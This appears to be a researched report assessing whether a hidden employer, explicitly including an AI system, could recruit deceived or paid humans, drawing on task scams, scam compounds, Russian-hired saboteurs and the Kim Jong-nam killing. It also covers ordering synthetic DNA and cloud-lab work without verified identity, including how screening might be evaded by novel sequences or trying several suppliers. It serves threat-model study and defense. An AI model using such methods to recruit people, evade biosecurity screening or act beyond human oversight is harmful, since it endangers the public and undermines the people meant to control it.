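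But the tasks are fake. A rating on a fake shopping website is worth nothing to anyone, and the scammer loses nothing if the worker gives every product five stars without looking. Task scams therefore show that some people will follow instructions from an employer they cannot identify, but not whether they would do useful work well, such as assembling a machine correctly or noticing a fault, or whether the employer could tell if they had.

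The deposits may also keep people working in a way that wages would not. Ruth continues partly to recover her own money. An employer that paid her $25 after each job would not give her that reason to stay, unless it held back some of her pay.

### How many people refuse

No reliable figure exists for how many people turn down these jobs. The closest is in the BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026), where 13.3 percent of job-scam reports included a loss, down from 17.2 percent in 2024. That figure covers only people who filed a report, and most people who delete a suspicious text probably never do, so the share of those approached who lose money is likely to be much lower.

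People who report no loss may also have done the work. Someone who deleted the first message and someone who completed 40 tasks but refused to pay the deposit would both count as having lost nothing. The difference is crucial for a hidden employer, because the second person did everything an ordinary job would have required.

The survey by Anagha and colleagues has the same problem. Either 21 or 33 of the 37 people paid no money (the survey's totals conflict), but some of them may still have done the tasks.

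A survey of the general population would not rely on complaints. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Personal fraud* (2026) reports that 2.7 percent of Australians were victims of a scam of any kind in 2024–25, down from 3.1 percent the year before. A similar survey could ask people whether they had received a task-scam offer, whether they had replied, how many tasks they had done and whether they had paid.

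Even a very high refusal rate might not stop an employer from finding workers, because messages cost little to send. If one person in 2,000 accepted, an employer that sent 200,000 messages would get 100 workers. If one in 1,000 of the others reported the message, there would also be about 200 complaints. Task scammers can tolerate complaints because they frequently change their phone numbers, websites and wallets. But an employer that wanted the same 100 people back the next month would have to stay reachable, which would give investigators more time to find it.

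## Fake job advertisements that lead to scam compounds

The "trainer" in a task scam may have answered a fake job advertisement too. In November 2025, a 33-year-old man from Ghana arrived in Cambodia to work as a receptionist for $1,000 a month. According to the Associated Press' *Lured into an online scam network*, he was trained to offer strangers easy work-from-home "jobs" online. When he realized this was a scam and wanted to leave, the people running it demanded $6,000 to let him go and beat him daily for a month, until police raided the site in January.

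Scam compounds recruit workers with fake job advertisements and use force to stop them from leaving. Task scammers cannot hold their workers this way. A hidden employer might likewise be able to recruit people with an advertisement but not hold them by force.

### From the advertisement to the locked gate

The advertised jobs are ordinary. Prothom Alo's *Employment scam* mentions computer operators, typists and call-center staff. In the Philippines, authorities arrested four people who had offered customer service jobs abroad at $800 to $1,000 a month, according to Daily Tribune's *4 suspected illegal recruiters nabbed in Palawan* (2025). Other advertisements are for programmers, interpreters or drivers.

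The recruiters then interview applicants. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed 19 survivors for *A Wicked Problem* (2026). One, from Bangladesh, had a Zoom interview with a typing test. Another, from Sri Lanka, sent in videos to show how well he typed and spoke English. These tests made the jobs look genuine, and presumably also helped the scammers find people who could write to victims quickly.

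The recruiter then books a flight. The recruit often travels on a tourist visa that will supposedly become a work permit. Some recruits pay to go. One family mortgaged its farm and pond and took out a bank loan to cover a $3,000 fee.

Somebody meets the recruit at the airport and drives them to the site, sometimes across another border. OHCHR's *Online Scam Operations and Trafficking into Forced Criminality in Southeast Asia* (2023) reports that some people did not know they had crossed from Thailand into Myanmar.

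Inside the compound, managers take the recruit's passport, often claiming that they need it for a visa, and many also take the recruit's phone. Survivors told OHCHR that they first saw a written contract at this point. One contract required a Bangladeshi man to make $200,000 for the company in 18 months, or about $365 a day.

The managers also charge recruits for their travel, training and living costs, and fine them for small offenses and missed targets. Suppose a worker arrives owing $4,500, and each month the managers credit him with $600 in wages but charge him $700. After a year, he owes $5,700. If another compound buys him, the debt may grow again.

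Workers who miss their targets may face beatings, electric shocks or days in a dark room. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound. Families may be able to buy a relative's release, but OHCHR cites ransom demands of up to $100,000.

### Why recruits believed the offer

Most recruits had a personal contact as well as an advertisement to rely on. In a survey of the 19 survivors, 37 percent said that someone they knew and trusted had recruited them, and another 37 percent had first heard of the job from such a person, about 14 people in all. The sample is small and not random, but in a separate study of 62 survivors, 79 percent got the job through acquaintances.

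Some of these acquaintances had also been deceived. A Thai woman's partner forwarded her a Facebook post about a restaurant job, and a friend with a genuine job in Cambodia told her that the hiring process resembled the one for that job. Others knew the jobs were fake. A man from India accepted an offer from a friend in his village, who had video-called him to show him the supposed office.

Compounds also use their captives to win new recruits' trust. Survivors described bounties of $300 to $2,000 for each new person, and managers told one man that he could leave if he found two people to replace him. Managers filmed another man for a recruitment video, and he later learned that it had persuaded other Bangladeshis to come. An employer without captives could offer referral bonuses, as many lawful companies do, but its workers would have to be happy enough with the job to recommend it.

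Just over a quarter of the survivors found the job through a "cold" search on social media, with no trusted person involved. A hidden employer could copy this part of the process most easily. Recruiters won these people over with several rounds of interviews, prompt replies, videos of contented staff and requests for official documents. They also made the job seem easy to leave, for example by telling a South African woman that she could quit within three months without penalty.

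### Warning signs that survivors missed

Survivors told OHCHR that they had ignored warning signs such as unusually high pay or an employer who did not ask for proof of education. A Bangladeshi engineer in a textile factory accepted a job as a computer operator at more than five times his salary. Recruiters have since learned to offer more believable wages, so a modest offer is weaker evidence of honesty than it used to be.

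Another sign was that some recruiters wanted people to leave within days, which gave them little time to check the offer. One man resigned from his job under pressure from the recruiter and then felt he had to go through with the move. Each step made it harder to turn back, as deposits do in a task scam.

Officials in Nigeria advise that genuine employers do not recruit through social media, ask for money upfront or bring workers in on tourist visas, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*. The warning about tourist visas is useful, but many honest offers would fail the other two tests, because online platforms have become the main way of recruiting migrants in some industries and countries, and migrants often pay brokers for real jobs.

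General warnings may not help much either. Of the 19 survivors, 79 percent had not known that scam compounds existed. A Vietnamese man had heard rumors but thought the compounds were all abroad, and his job was in Vietnam. A Chinese woman signed papers warning about trafficking when she applied for a passport, but did not read them.

### What the estimates count

Estimates of the workforce are often older than they appear. The table includes figures from a United States Institute of Peace study (USIP, 2024), from UN Geneva (2026), and from the Associated Press article *Criminal gangs increasingly lure people to work in online scam centers* (2026), which covers an announcement by the UN's migration agency, the International Organization for Migration (IOM).

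| Source | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHCHR, 2023 | 120,000 in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia | People forced to run scams | Unpublished information |
| USIP, 2024 | 305,000 in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos | Scammers | An estimate for each country |
| OHCHR, 2026 | At least 300,000 | People working in scam operations | Earlier publications, including USIP's |
| UN Geneva, 2026 | 66 countries | Victims' countries of origin | Interpol cases from January 2023 to March 2025 |
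| Associated Press, July 2026 | Over 3,500 people from nearly 40 countries | Victims the IOM helped from 2022 to 2025 | The IOM's own cases |
| Associated Press, November 2026 | 182 confirmed sites and about 300 suspected | Scam sites in Cambodia | Records of the watchdog CyberScamMonitor |

USIP's numbers for Myanmar and Cambodia are the same as those OHCHR published in 2023 without giving a method. The 2026 figure of at least 300,000 is therefore not a new count, so it cannot be used to tell whether the workforce has grown or shrunk since 2023. New Lines Institute (2026), a research organization in Washington, repeats the 300,000 figure.

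The same number can also refer to all scam-centre workers or only to those who were trafficked. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (July 2026) reported up to 300,000 workers, many of whom had answered fake advertisements. The Associated Press, covering the IOM's warning, wrote that criminals had been trafficking hundreds of thousands of people. If many workers came willingly, the number of people deceived could be well below 300,000.

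Estimates of the industry's income depend on the same headcounts. USIP assumed that 500,000 scammers worldwide each brought in $350 a day, which comes to $63.9 billion a year.

Counts of victims' nationalities are more reliable, but a rising count does not prove that recruitment is growing, because a running total of countries can only rise. The UN's drugs and crime office found victims from more than 50 countries, according to Fortune (2025), and the IOM's director-general, Amy Pope, gave a figure of more than 80 in July 2026. Fortune also reports that compounds now employ more young people from Myanmar and Cambodia.

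### Raids and relocations

In February 2025, Thailand cut electricity, internet access and fuel supplies to compounds across the border in Myanmar. About 7,000 people left the compounds in just over two weeks, and Scroll's *Thousands working in cyber-scam centres rescued from Myanmar as Thailand launches crackdown* reports that Thai police were preparing for 10,000. The 7,000 were less than 6 percent of the 120,000 people OHCHR had estimated for Myanmar. In October, a raid on KK Park, a large compound in the same area, freed more than 1,000 others.

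Cambodia began a much larger crackdown in late 2025. By September 2026 its government claimed to have dismantled all the larger compounds. Tens of thousands of former workers reached the capital, Phnom Penh, and hundreds were still stranded there in November. Raids like these can increase the number of people who ask agencies such as the IOM for help, even if fewer people remain inside the compounds.

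Observers told OHCHR that scam compounds soon reopened or moved after a raid and found new recruits, and that some could relocate within 24 hours. USIP reports that in August 2022, buses took large numbers of workers away from compounds in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, a week before police arrived.

### Workers who knew about the fraud

Some workers knew the job involved scams. A man from Myanmar who was in hiding after joining protests against the military knew this when he accepted work in Shwe Kokko, a scam center on the Thai border, but he felt he had no other option. A survivor from Uganda, homeless after his release, considered going back because he would at least have food there.

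There is no reliable figure for how many people knew what the work was when they came to the compounds. Of 6,364 people removed from a special economic zone in Laos between September 2022 and December 2024, officials recognized only 25 as trafficking victims. But Amnesty International interviewed 73 people released from Cambodian compounds and judged all of them to be victims, according to NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026). Screening in Laos may have been poor, and people willing to speak to Amnesty may not be typical.

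Under the legal definition of trafficking, a person's consent does not matter if the trafficker used force, deception or certain other means. Someone who agreed to run scams but did not expect to be locked in can therefore count as a victim. Most people who knew they were coming to run scams had not expected confinement or severe violence, but OHCHR reports that they suffered the same abuse as everyone else.

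### AI tools in the compounds

Scam operators use AI to write scripts in many languages, choose targets and make fake videos of people they impersonate. They have also used it to search social media for people who seem short of money or unhappy at work, so that recruiters can approach them with fake jobs. An AI system acting as a hidden employer could use the same method to find workers.

In 2024 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime said that scam groups still preferred human models for some frauds because software for faking live video was inadequate, though that software has been improving since. The captives mostly write and talk to people online, and an AI system might do much of that itself. Such a system would have more use for people who can carry, connect or repair things, and the compounds provide little evidence about whether force could make people do that work well.

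### Deceit at hiring and force afterwards

People lured to the compounds usually found out almost at once that they had been deceived. The Ghanaian man found out during or soon after his training. A Filipino hired online as a "virtual assistant" had to report for work on November 7, 2026, and found that the job was scamming, according to Daily Tribune's *Fake FBI office found in Ilocos Norte scam hub raid; 11 rescued* (2026). Once workers know, compounds rely on guards, walls, debt and the loss of their passports to keep them there.

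Officials and armed groups often protect these arrangements. Survivors saw police collect money from managers, and some said that immigration officers had guided them to their traffickers. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has concluded that large scam centers "could not exist without some official complicity". According to New Lines Institute, special economic zones, where governments loosened regulations to attract investors, have given the gangs an ideal place to operate.

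An AI system with no people working for it could write the advertisement, run the interview and pay for the flight. It would need people to take workers' passports and guard the gates if the workers had to stay after discovering a crime.

But some employers that deceive their workers may not need guards. Workers in the compounds quickly find out that they were deceived because the job is visibly fraud, whereas Crypto AG's staff could spend years making encryption machines without learning who owned the company. The compounds also pay less than they promise. Most of the survivors OHCHR interviewed received some wages, but none received the full salary. People might have much less reason to leave an employer that gave them ordinary-looking work and paid them as promised.

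### Hiring people to guard the workers

A hidden employer could try to pay people who already confine workers to do so on its behalf. The businessman She Zhijiang did something like this at Shwe Kokko, where his company made a deal with a firm owned by a local armed group. According to USIP, the group supplied land and security and let the company govern the area in practice. Thai police detained him in August 2022, but his company's illegal activities in the border area were still expanding in May 2024, so such a place may not need its founder to be present once it is running.

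Copying the arrangement would take a great deal of money, since the contract for the first phase of construction alone was worth $260 million. Besides money, She had a company registered in Hong Kong and business partners who could negotiate for him. An AI system would need people to fill these roles. They might not know that their client was an AI, but they would know that they were arranging to hold people captive, so the plan would depend on willing criminals as well as deceived workers.

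The employer would also have to trust its guards. An armed group that controls the gate can raise its price, sell the workers or take over the business, and the employer could hardly go to court. Protection can also disappear when politics changes. Myanmar's elected government closed Shwe Kokko with Thailand's help in December 2020, but the compound reopened immediately after the military coup in February 2021.

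Guards would be less useful for forcing people to do skilled work. A manager at a scam compound can judge workers by how much money they bring in each day, without understanding how they earned it. If a captive had to maintain a power station, the guards would need someone who could recognize bad work, and the captive would have a strong reason to hide or cause faults.

A smaller operation would cost less. The one in Ilocos Norte, in the Philippines, allegedly needed only three people to hold 11 workers in a building. But imprisoning workers gives people outside a reason to look for them. The partner of the man hired as a virtual assistant complained to the authorities, who raided the operation a week after the date he was told to start work. The family of a deceived worker who goes home every evening has less reason to call the police. Cambodia stepped up its crackdown partly because of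 international pressure over the death of a South Korean student whom a scam operation had forced to work.

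## Strangers hired online for sabotage and political acts

Unlike a scam compound, a hidden employer who wants a single harmful act may not need guards, because the worker may finish before learning the truth or may knowingly commit a crime for the money.

### Rally props for a Russian company

In August 2016 Harry Miller, a Trump supporter in Florida, built a cage on the back of his flatbed truck. At a rally in West Palm Beach, it held a person dressed as an imprisoned Hillary Clinton. The people running a Facebook page called "Being Patriotic" had asked him to build it and paid him between $500 and $1,000 for materials. Months later, FBI agents talked to him at his home for almost six hours.

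Miller told CNN (2018) that he had "not one clue" he was dealing with Russians. He had spoken to them by phone several times and noticed that one man's English was not fluent, but took him for an immigrant who supported Trump.

The page belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that ran fake American accounts on social media. By July 2016 it had more than 80 people working on the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. The indictment does not allege that any American knowingly took part. An indictment is only an accusation, but Miller's account matches it on this point.

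Special counsel Robert Mueller's report to the U.S. Department of Justice on Russian interference describes the company's routine for holding rallies that its staff could not attend. Staff used a fake account to announce each rally and message the account's followers. They then asked an interested American to coordinate it, usually claiming that they had a prior commitment or were elsewhere in the country. Mueller's investigators identified dozens of these rallies. Some drew hundreds of people, while others seem to have drawn almost nobody.

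The company also paid for individual performances. The woman who played Clinton received more than $1,000 for appearing in Florida and New York. Others taught self-defense classes or walked around New York dressed as Santa Claus in a Trump mask. In May 2016 an American stood outside the White House with a sign that read "Happy 55th Birthday Dear Boss". According to the indictment, as reprinted in the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*, the company had said the sign was for "our boss" and "our funder". This was apparently true, since Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman who funded the company, turned 55 three days later.

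The company needed accounts to pay these people, and it got them with stolen identities. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that staff used real Americans' Social Security numbers and birth dates to open four accounts at a US bank and others at PayPal. They also bought fake driver's licenses. Identity checks at the bank and PayPal therefore did not reveal who the client was.

Miller thought he knew what the cage was for, and he agreed with the cause. The company had a different aim, and on one day in November 2016 it organized rallies in New York both for and against the president-elect. Workers who already believe in a cause need little pay and may ask few questions, but an employer can get only certain kinds of work from them.

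The other people at a rally could also make it seem genuine. Florine Gruen Goldfarb, whose Facebook page had promoted the Florida events, still doubted in 2018 that Russians had been involved, because she knew everyone at the event she attended. Talking to one another would only have reassured the attendees there, since none of them had anything to hide.

The earliest known rally took place in November 2015, and the company was still hiring in February 2017. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that Russians had bought political advertisements, and one of the company's employees wrote to a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity". The arrangement had lasted nearly two years, but most of the people hired did one or two small jobs.

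### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

In February 2017 Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, approached Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur. They put VX, a nerve agent, on his face, and he died within two hours. Both women said they thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show. Prosecutors argued that they had meant to kill him, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Jong Nam murder accused seen playing pranks before, says lawyer* (2018).

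Much of the evidence about Aisyah's recruitment fits her story. Her lawyer said someone introduced her to a man called "James" at a shopping center on January 5 (SBS's *Kim Jong-Nam murder suspect 'met with alleged North Korean agent'*). "James" was a North Korean posing as Japanese. She did her first pranks that day and received 400 ringgit, about $102 (KSL's *Court told woman in Kim Jong Nam killing was paid for pranks*). The lead police investigator confirmed the payment when her lawyer questioned him (Radio Free Asia's *North Korea Paid Kim Murder Suspect for Pranks, Malaysian Investigator Testifies*). DW's *The Kim Jong Nam murder trial* reports that the organizers allegedly held test runs in hotels, shopping malls and the airport, and promised the women $100 to $200 each time.

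If this account is right, Aisyah had 39 days of experience suggesting that the job was harmless. A client who wants one terrible act can first pay for several innocent ones, and a worker who judges the client by those will reasonably but wrongly expect the next one to be innocent too.

In August 2018 the judge ruled that the women had a case to answer and inferred a "well-planned conspiracy" between them and four North Koreans, according to Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018). He thought the women looked tense on the security footage, and found it suspicious that they had gone to a different floor to wash their hands. But a performer might also want to wash liquid off her hands, and might well be nervous about tricking a stranger.

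No court decided what the women had believed. Malaysia freed Aisyah in March 2019. Doan pleaded guilty the next month to causing injury and received a sentence of three years and four months, according to BenarNews' *Murder Charge Dropped for Second Defendant in Killing of Kim Jong Nam* (2019). The Christian Science Monitor's *Indonesian woman freed 2 years after killing* explains that murder in Malaysia requires an intent to kill. Lawyers use the term "innocent agent" for a person whom a criminal uses without that person's knowledge.

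"James" dealt with Aisyah in person rather than remotely, and the judge found that the four North Koreans were at the airport during the attack. They left the country the same morning, according to DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial*, so the women were the only suspects police could hold.

### Sabotage in Europe and Ukraine since 2022

Russia has used strangers much more widely since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its intelligence services turned to criminals, migrants and unemployed people because European countries had expelled hundreds of their officers. Many of the recruiters used to work for Wagner, a mercenary group that Prigozhin led until his death in 2023, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026). *Students recruited via Telegram,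 amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) describes the outsourcing as still under way in October 2026.

The most detailed count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, 31 of them in Poland. An earlier edition listed 110. Of the 41 added since, 29 happened before the earlier count ended, so that count missed at least a fifth of the incidents in the period it covered. The new count probably misses many recent cases too, because officials often say nothing until an investigation is over.

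Other counts use different definitions. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* cites a count, limited to arson and serious sabotage, of two incidents in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024.

ICCT's data cover 172 people, about 95 percent of whom had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Eleven were under 18, the youngest of them 16, and another 14 were between 18 and 21. The largest group were migrants and refugees from former Soviet countries, mostly in their thirties to fifties and short of money. About a quarter of the 172 had a criminal record. Roughly 90 percent worked with at least one other person, although "disposable" agents are thought to work alone.

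Handlers often began with a simple task for a very small sum, then offered more money for more serious acts. Half of the 172 traveled to another country to do the job, and most of those who traveled received only a few hundred euros. The amounts in the table below are small given the possible prison sentences. They come from different years and currencies, and some are offers that may never have been paid.

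| Job | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building the cage, including materials | $500–1,000 | CNN |
| Playing Clinton at two rallies | Over $1,000 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Each prank before the killing of Kim Jong-nam | $100–200 promised | DW |
| Filming vandalism at a British mosque | £100 offered | ICCT |
| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 offered | ICCT |
| Burning a London warehouse | £9,000, which handlers reportedly reduced | The Moscow Times |

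### Knowing the crime but not the client

A person who agrees to burn a building knows it is a crime, so most of these recruits were not unwitting in the way Miller was, but many may not have known whom they were working for. ICCT found a clear pro-Kremlin stance in 26 people, all but one of whom knew they were serving Russian intelligence. Thus 25 of 172, or about 15 percent, certainly knew. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the others did. ICCT writes that the youngest recruits were often unaware of the true client, and Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe* uses the phrase "potentially unwitting" in reporting on RUSI's research.

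Handlers sometimes lied about the purpose of a crime as well as about who the client was. After one arson attempt failed, they offered a reward in a white supremacist chat group and falsely claimed that people of color lived in the house. Anyone who accepted would have known they were attacking a home, but would have done it for a cause unrelated to the client's.

Sending a parcel can look like an ordinary errand. In August 2026 a court in Stuttgart tried three Ukrainians who had allegedly sent two parcels containing GPS trackers toward Ukraine. Their alleged aim was to learn how a delivery company worked before sending other parcels that would catch fire. *Ukrainian man sentenced in Germany over alleged Russian sabotage plot* (Simsek, 2026) reports that the court sentenced one man to a year and three months and acquitted the other two. The acquittals suggest how hard it can be to prove what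 someone knew when the act itself looks innocent. They do not establish that the two men were deceived, because a court must also acquit people whose guilt it doubts.

### Failed jobs and faked results

Estimates conflict on how many plots fail. According to DW, the earlier edition of ICCT's count listed 89 acts carried out and 21 foiled, or 19 percent of the total. The *Financial Times* reported that authorities had stopped more plots than they had missed. Both could be right only if authorities had stopped at least 69 more plots that the researchers did not know about. That is possible, since intelligence services keep many successes secret, but it cannot be checked. Even an act that is carried out can do much less damage than the client wanted.

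A case in Wrocław, Poland, shows how a recruit can plan to cheat a client who is not there to see the work. Serhij, a 49-year-old Ukrainian refugee, had talked for months on Telegram with a supposed businessman from Kyiv, who invited him to a meeting and then offered him $4,000 to burn a building. Serhij chose a target and bought materials, but he told investigators that he then changed his mind and planned to collect the money by sending a picture of a building that had already burned down in Germany. Police arrested him as he waited for a bus out of Poland. This account comes from *TAJNI RAT RUSIJE U EVROPI*, an article in the Serbian tabloid Kurir, and Serhij had an obvious reason to say he had given up the plan.

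A remote client can send someone to inspect the work and can punish mistakes. In Lithuania, after an attack on a manufacturer of military equipment in September 2024, the organizers sent a Cuban man to inspect the damage. A second team then failed to set the equipment alight. Handlers reportedly cut the pay of Dylan Earl, who led the arson at the London warehouse, because he had not waited for their final approval.

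Poor work matters less to Russia than to most employers. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, points out in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks frighten people and use up security services' resources. By contrast, an AI system that needed a cable connected or a machine repaired would gain nothing from a failed attempt.

### Who gets caught

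Nobody seems to have published the share of recruits whom police arrest. It can't be calculated from ICCT's data on 172 people, because researchers usually learn about recruits through arrests and trials. In 2025 German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts but rarely identified those responsible. Arrests are common in the cases that become public, but those cases may be a small part of the total.

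Those who are caught can receive long sentences. Babel's *FT* reports that Earl was sentenced to 23 years. Censor.NET's *Arson attacks ordered by Russia*, which relies on the Ukrainian security service, reports that two 27-year-old foreigners were sentenced to 12 years in Ukraine for arson. One had attracted a recruiter's attention with pro-Russian comments on Telegram and then brought in an acquaintance. They set fire to an administrative building the day after they reached Chernivtsi, and officers arrested them while they were preparing another attack.

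Police can arrest recruits repeatedly without reaching the person who hires them. In the Stuttgart case, the orders came through intermediaries in Mariupol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* describes a Cuban-born dance teacher living in Russia who recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. Serbia arrested 11 people suspected of stunts such as leaving pigs' heads outside mosques around Paris, but a twelfth, who had reportedly trained them, remains at large.

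### What a state can offer

These cases are strong evidence that a hidden employer could buy a few harmful acts. Strangers accept such work for a few hundred or a few thousand euros, and an arrest often does not lead back to the organizer. Doubters can reply that the work is unreliable and that the organizers depended on resources an AI system would not automatically have. The project that included the Internet Research Agency's American work had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month in September 2016. Russia can also shelter its handlers from foreign police and draw on sympathizers who offer their services.

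Some of the most serious acts also involved people Russia already had reason to trust. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland, narrowly failing to derail a train, and escaped to Belarus. At least one had reportedly worked with Russian intelligence for some time and taken part in an earlier attack on a factory.

An AI system would have no handler for police to arrest, which might partly make up for having no friendly state to protect it. But it would still depend on accounts and computers that authorities could shut down, unless it hired human intermediaries in a country that protected them. Those intermediaries could then sell what they knew or start taking orders from that country's government.

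## Ordering laboratory work and manufactured parts without a verified identity

Many of the saboteurs Russia hired knew they were committing crimes, and some did the work badly or planned to fake it. A client who needs a gene, an experiment or a metal part can instead buy it from a lawful company, and needs to know only what to order. The company has already trained its staff, checks their work, and will often replace a faulty product.

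Ordering laboratory work and manufactured parts answers two objections to relying on deceived workers, that skilled people are hard to recruit and that a distant client can't inspect their work. But skilled staff may recognize a dangerous order that a delivery driver would miss, and some of their employers check who is buying.

### An order for synthetic DNA

Suppose a researcher wants an enzyme that removes stains in cold water. She pastes the sequence of its gene, a string of letters standing for chemical units called nucleotides, into a supplier's website. The supplier's machines build DNA with that sequence, and a technician who may see only an order number mails it to her.

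In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how suppliers like his company check DNA orders. They compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

The first check can establish that an order resembles something known to be dangerous. It is worse at predicting what the DNA would do, and Gammack warns that it becomes less reliable as AI helps people design sequences unlike anything in nature. It also can't show why a customer wants the DNA, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker might order the same thing. Someone therefore has to investigate the doubtful cases. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told KBIA, a Missouri public radio station, that a near match takes up the time of "a highly-paid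 employee", who must find out who is ordering and whether they are allowed to.

The check on the customer can establish that a real person works at a real institution with a plausible use for the DNA, but not who asked that person to place the order or where the tube goes after delivery. An AI system without an institution would have trouble answering a supplier's questions, but the supplier has most reason to ask them when the sequence looks dangerous. Yudkowsky's scenario involves entirely new proteins, so the sequence check might find nothing to prompt a check on the customer.

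In a test that MIT researchers published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that their screening should have stopped.

### The American rules

The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010 as voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The industry turned this guidance into common standards and updated them in 2017.

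In April 2024 the White House science office made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. Researchers with that funding were to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the office's new framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, part of the US health department. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance in a statement they had to renew every year, and they had to promise to tell federally funded customers within 72 hours if they stopped complying, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this had left dangerous gaps, and called for independent assessors to test suppliers' performance.

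President Trump ordered federal agencies on May 5, 2025 to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and commentators disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* treats the order as cancelling the funding requirement, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected a stricter standard to begin on October 13, 2026. That standard would have required suppliers to catch sequences based on what they do, not just what they resemble, and the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

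The White House finally issued a replacement on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the policy's main requirements. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Their screening software must pass tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will also test the suppliers. Machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory must generally block any job that verified software has not authorized.

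The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks it can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. NIST's part depends on funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that the money would arrive in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

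A larger limit is that the policy covers only people who take federal research money. A hidden client is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the new rules will affect it only if suppliers apply the same checks to everyone. Some probably will, because running two systems is awkward, and 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes for this effect. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and Gammack points out that a company that skips it may win the order.

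Congress could close this gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write screening rules. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the same name, suppliers would have to verify customers' identities and undergo audits. Civil penalties could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations. A related House bill dates from August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and NTI is already urging the next Congress to merge them.

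The proposal has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter in favor of mandatory screening. The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

### How much protection partial screening gives

A client needs only one supplier to accept the order. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

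Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screened orders, and 90 percent of those would catch a particular dangerous order. A client who picked one supplier at random would be refused 72 percent of the time. If the client tried five, and their decisions were independent, all five would refuse only about 19 percent of the time (0.72 to the power 5).

This makes repeated attempts look safer for the client than they would be. Under the November policy, verified screening software must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a client who kept trying could leave a series of reports. These reports would help investigators most if the supplier had checked the customer's identity properly or the delivery address led to someone who knew more. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep clients from learning which suppliers are lax, and is looking for better ways to pass warnings to the police.

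### Contract and cloud laboratories

A client who cannot use DNA, or does not want to handle it, can pay a laboratory to run the experiment. At a contract research organization, the client usually describes the work to a scientist, who asks questions and prepares a quote. Both sides sign a contract naming the customer and stating who owns the results. Staff then check that the work is feasible and can be done safely in the building. Clients often keep their aims confidential for commercial reasons, so a technician may test a coded sample for months without learning what it is for.

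A cloud laboratory runs experiments that customers order remotely, with machines doing much of the work. The Taipei Times (2022) wrote that two American companies, Emerald and Strateos, "in theory" let anyone with a laptop and credit card use a world-class laboratory. Cloud laboratories may ask for much more than a card, though, because they also have to agree with customers on prices, liability and what may enter the building.

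Cloud laboratory companies want to remove much of the contact between customers and staff. According to Drug Discovery & Development, a trade publication, one test of a true cloud laboratory is whether customers can run experiments from a computer at any hour without visiting. This saves honest researchers time, but it also gives staff fewer chances to notice that a customer can't explain the work.

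Shipping can reveal more about a client than the account does. If the client sends samples or wants material back, someone must pack and receive them, and carriers have rules for biological goods. A client who wants only measurements can download them, as ProxyPics' clients download photographs, and may never need to give a working address.

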